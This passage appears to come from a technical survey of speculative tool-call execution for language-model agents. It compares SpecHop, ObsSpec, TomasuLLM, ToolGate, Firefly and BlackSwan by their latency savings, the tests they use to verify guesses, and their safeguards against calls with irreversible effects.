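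3. Thread C continues from 1920 and searches for the director of *Cage of Gold*.
4. Thread A's search confirms Paul Wendkos. The *verifier*, a program that compares each guess with the real sub-answer, accepts the guess. SpecHop *commits* to thread B, which means that it treats B's history as settled, and drops thread A.
5. Thread B's search gives 1925, so the verifier rejects 1920. SpecHop rolls back to thread B, discards thread C and anything that followed from it, and continues from 1925.

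Thread C's search didn't depend on the wrong year, but SpecHop discards it anyway and starts it again. The test used by Ye and colleagues would have kept it, because the next call was the same.

### The best possible saving

The most that guessing can save depends on how often the guesses are right and how long each part of a hop takes. Let T_tool be the average time for the real tool to return its output and the model to take it in, T_sim the same for the simulator, and T_model the time the model needs to write its next step. Saberi and colleagues define two ratios:

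α = T_sim / T_tool

β = T_model / T_tool

They write p for the probability that a guess leads the agent to the same next state as the real output. Without guesses, a hop takes T_model + T_tool. Now suppose that a perfect verifier could recognise a right guess as soon as the simulator wrote it. The agent would wait T_sim after a right guess and T_tool after a wrong one, so an average hop would take

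T_model + p · T_sim + (1 − p) · T_tool

The *relative latency* is this time divided by the ordinary time. Dividing top and bottom by T_tool gives

(β + pα + 1 − p) / (1 + β) = 1 − p(1 − α) / (1 + β)

With p = 0.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, if the tool takes 10 seconds, the simulator takes 1 and the model takes 3. An ordinary hop then takes 13 seconds. With the perfect verifier, a hop takes 4 seconds after a right guess and 13 after a wrong one, averaging 8.5. The relative latency is 8.5/13 ≈ 0.65, a saving of about 35%.

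The term 1/(1 + β) is the tool's share of the ordinary running time, and it limits the total saving. On the tasks that Bai and colleagues timed, that share was 16 to 37%, so guessing with the same p and α could save at most 7 to 17% of the running time.

A real verifier must wait for the real output, but the other threads can work in the meantime. If SpecHop opened its threads in batches and waited for each batch to finish, two threads would save 23% in the example and three would save 30%. The version that Saberi and colleagues tested opens a new thread whenever it can, so it comes closer to the limit.

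The saving can't quite reach the limit on a short task, because the answer isn't final until the last real output arrives. For a task with N calls, Ye and colleagues derive a similar formula in which the saving is multiplied by (N − 1)/N. This fits SpecHop's best result, a calculated saving of 40% against a limit of 50%. The questions behind that result took about five calls on average, and four-fifths of 50% is 40%.

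### What SpecHop saved

Saberi and colleagues used three sets of multi-hop questions and two search tools, one for a local copy of Wikipedia and a much slower one for the web. The main agent was an eight-billion-parameter model trained to write sub-questions. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of guesses that succeeded and the percentage of time saved.

| Tool and simulator | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | DeepResearch-9K |
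|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, Llama 3.1 8B | 27 / 9 | 42 / 14 | 39 / 12 |
| Local search, Qwen 3 8B | 15 / 5 | 34 / 11 | 25 / 8 |
| Web search, Llama 3.1 8B | 28 / 22 | 41 / 28 | 35 / 24 |
| Web search, Qwen 3 8B | 18 / 12 | 33 / 22 | 31 / 22 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | 41 / 24 | 49 / 28 | 44 / 26 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | 68 / 40 | 50 / 31 | 45 / 29 |

Llama's guesses were about equally good for both tools, but they saved roughly twice as much time on web searches because those involved more waiting.

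The share of exactly correct answers stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent's in every configuration. The verifier was essential to this result. When the agent relied on Llama's guesses alone and never searched, its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 38.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 32.0% to 12.3% on DeepResearch-9K.

Saberi and colleagues calculated the savings in the table by running the calls one at a time, recording how long each took, and working out how long the threads would have taken in parallel. They also ran the threads live on 42 to 44 questions from each set, with GPT-4o guessing the results of web searches, and saved 22% to 28%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the live saving was 28%, compared with 40% in the table, mainly because only 53% of the guesses succeeded on this smaller sample. The calculation for the same questions gave 25%.

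On DeepResearch-9K, a 29% saving in time came with an increase in web searches per question from 5.5 to 12.1, and in requests to the main model from 5.5 to 21.7. At commercial rates, this would raise the cost of a question from $0.06 to $0.19. A limit of three threads would lower the cost to $0.16 and still save 25% of the time.

### Tests of agreement

The safest test requires the simulated output to match the real one byte for byte, and AOSpec also uses it. *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this test when training agents by reinforcement learning, because any false output that passed would become part of the training data. The agents type commands into a terminal, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts the outputs. Of 47,762 predictions, 66.4% matched exactly and 30.5% led to a rollback. In the remaining 3.1%, the command finished before the prediction did.

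This is about twice the best rate in AOSpec's tests, probably because ObsSpec's agents often read files they had created or inspected earlier. The command that prints a file made up 41% of the calls, and the model predicted its output correctly 80% of the time. The rate was 48.5% for Python commands and close to zero for the command that gives the date.

Guessing reduced running time by 9.3% for an agent with eight billion parameters and 14.2% for one with 32 billion. SpecHop's formula would allow a reduction of about 29% for the smaller agent, since tools took 47% of its time. But ObsSpec runs every command in order and never starts one based on an unchecked guess, so it can only overlap running a command with writing the next one. The agents in training also share processors, so work on one agent's wrong guesses slows the others down. When Montgomery and colleagues allowed eight guesses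 per command instead of one, the share of commands with a matching guess rose by only 2.6 percentage points, and the running time rose by 25%.

SpecHop's verifier is more lenient. It ignores capitalization, accents and punctuation, but requires numbers of two or more digits to agree. It then accepts a guess if either the guess or the real answer contains the other, or if enough of their words match. One measure of word overlap is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words the two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It must be at least 0.55.

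People checked 250 guesses that the verifier had accepted and 250 that it had rejected. One of the acceptances and about 25 of the rejections were wrong. Nearly all the answers were short, and the verifier did worse on the 26 with more than 50 characters, where 88% of the guesses it accepted were right and it accepted only 35% of the guesses it should have.

In the audio pipeline, a wrong guess could pass the check. Suppose the simulator predicts the transcript "Marie can meet the client in Paris on Friday", but the speaker says that she can't. Five of the important words match, so the similarity is at least 5/7, or 0.71. SpecHop's rule would accept the guess, and the French translation would mean the opposite of the recording. SpecHop keeps an accepted guess in its context in place of the real answer, so no later step would have the correct wording.

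Another approach is never to treat a prediction as evidence. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted outputs only to draft later calls for a coding agent. Each drafted call runs for real in a private copy of the files. Before the agent receives the result, a program checks that the agent has now asked for the same call, that the files the call read haven't changed since, and that its output and effects are still valid. The standard for treating two outputs as the same depends on the tool. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of these checks and found none that had wrongly accepted a result. Tasks ran 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three coding benchmarks.

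### Mending a filename or redoing a translation

If the simulator predicts output.wav and Text-to-Speech returns speech_0413.wav, the guess fails both byte identity and SpecHop's rule. The agent then discards the enhancement call and writes it again with only the filename changed. If the call hasn't run yet, a program could change the name without another request to the model. The program would need to know which argument came from the Text-to-Speech call, and a placeholder such as #E1, stored with the guessed name, would record that. Neither SpecHop nor ObsSpec repairs guesses this way.

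A wrong transcript can't be mended in this way once the translation has run, because the agent has to translate the real text.

### Calls with lasting effects

Checking a guess requires the real output, so this approach saves waiting time but not tool calls. It also can't help a planner whose tools are unavailable.

Wrong guesses do little harm when the tool is a search engine, because the agent can ignore a search it didn't need. Ye and colleagues allow early calls only if they have no visible effects or the agent can reverse their effects. Restoring the agent's earlier context is not enough, because it doesn't undo an email or a booking (*Atomix*, 2026).

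TomasuLLM keeps file changes in private copies until the checks are complete, and it blocks network messages from early calls. If it can't trace or contain a call's effects, it delays the call until its turn. Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule in AOSpec. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back irreversible effects for longer, until it can check the task as a whole.

A program also needs a way to decide which calls must wait. *SPECMEM* (2026) reports a simulation with 14 unsafe tools, including ones that moved money or deleted data. Allowing only the early calls that seemed likely to be right reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Deciding by each tool's declared side effects prevented every wrong irreversible call, as it must if the declarations are correct. An unsafe tool declared safe would get past this check. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) suggests other safeguards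 for tools that change data, such as a trial run without real effects or confirmation by a person.

### Admitting only verified results

Planners that run one tool at a time can still keep predictions separate from facts. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *trusted state*, a list of named values and their types. Each tool has a contract made up of a *precondition*, which specifies what the trusted state must contain before the tool may run, and a *postcondition*, which specifies what the output must look like before the program adds it to the state.

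In the audio pipeline, the precondition for speech recognition could be that the state contains an audio file with the name given in the call. If a simulator made up the name enhanced_output.wav, the state would not contain that file and the precondition would block the call. A planner could still use simulated values in a draft, but only values returned by a tool could enter the trusted state.

ToolGate's experiments checked real tool outputs, not predicted ones. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three kinds of task from the MCP-Universe benchmark was 57.0% with contracts and 37.6% without them. Removing only the preconditions lowered the rate to 52.5%, and removing only the postconditions lowered it to 46.2%. The contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls, including 8.4% for invented values or entities and 6.3% for empty results.

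These figures are less precise than they look. The main scores on code repository management tasks are all multiples of 1/33, which implies there were only 33 such tasks. ToolGate led the best rival by two of them. Some of the scores without contracts, such as 26.8%, don't match any whole number of tasks out of 33, so they can't come from a single run on the same set.

A contract can also accept an incorrect value of the right kind. For example, a postcondition that requires only non-empty English text would accept a transcript with the wrong words.

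### Simulators that return an error

A simulator can avoid inventing many outputs by using records of real calls. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for training agents. They first had a model explore 993 real tools and saved every call with its output. When an agent in training makes a call with the same arguments as a saved one, the simulator returns the saved output unchanged. If there are only similar calls, a language model can return a saved output if the calls mean the same thing, or write a new output based on the saved ones if they differ in a small detail, such as the file format. If the meaning is different, it returns an error.

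Lu and colleagues report that, excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs. Of all 124,765 calls in their evaluation, the simulator answered 51.5% with a saved output and 13.8% with a generated one, and rejected 34.7%. An exact copy isn't always the right answer, because for 18.4% of calls the saved output came from a differently worded call and a language model had judged it acceptable.

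Training with this simulator raised a four-billion-parameter model's success rate on new Firefly tasks from 28.1% to 41.5%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 42.2%. The model also improved on other benchmarks, including simulated customer service for a shop, where its score rose from 49.1% to 62.7%. The gain comes from the whole procedure, including the training tasks. Training the same model on Claude's correct solutions to those tasks, without reinforcement learning, raised its Firefly score to 38.5%. Lu and colleagues did not compare their simulator with one that always makes up an answer.

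The errors can mislead a planner. If an agent finds a valid route that nobody explored, the simulator will reject it as if the call were wrong. A separate message such as "no record" would be better because it would show that the real tool might still work.

### Testing facts before acting

The third safeguard uses a prediction to look for mistakes in a call before it runs. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, apply it to every call that would change data. Their system, BlackSwan, has four steps:

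1. The agent proposes a call, which the program holds back.
2. The model predicts what the call should achieve.
3. The model lists specific ways in which the call could be wrong, and links each suspicion to a variable or argument in the call.
4. The agent tests the suspicions against earlier outputs or with new calls that only read data.

If the agent confirms any suspected problem with a call, it doesn't send the call and writes a new one. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. It is more likely to find the cancellation if it looks for evidence that the list is wrong.

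The method would suit a plan that contains simulated values, although Oh and colleagues didn't test this. If a call to cancel an order contains a predicted order number, the model can treat that argument as uncertain, and the agent can look up the order before cancelling it. A planner could also check a simulated forecast before booking an outdoor table.

The main tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 457 functions, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On the 417 hardest tasks, BlackSwan completed 84.7%, compared with 58.4% for a ReAct agent. The best earlier method, ACCORD, looks for evidence that a call is right. It scored 69.8% in its own paper and 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

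BlackSwan did better when it wrote down its suspicions before testing them. With the model's longer reasoning turned off, it completed 81.6% of the hard tasks this way, compared with 72.7% when it formed suspicions during the tests. Checklists of what had to be true, also written in advance, gave 76.0%. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and tests its doubts at the same time tends to choose doubts it can easily dismiss.

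BlackSwan used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computation as ReAct, depending on the model and settings. Much of this computation went into writing new actions, because BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of those it checked. It also lets a call proceed if the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion, so a predicted value that no read-only tool can look up could still be used in a payment or a deletion.
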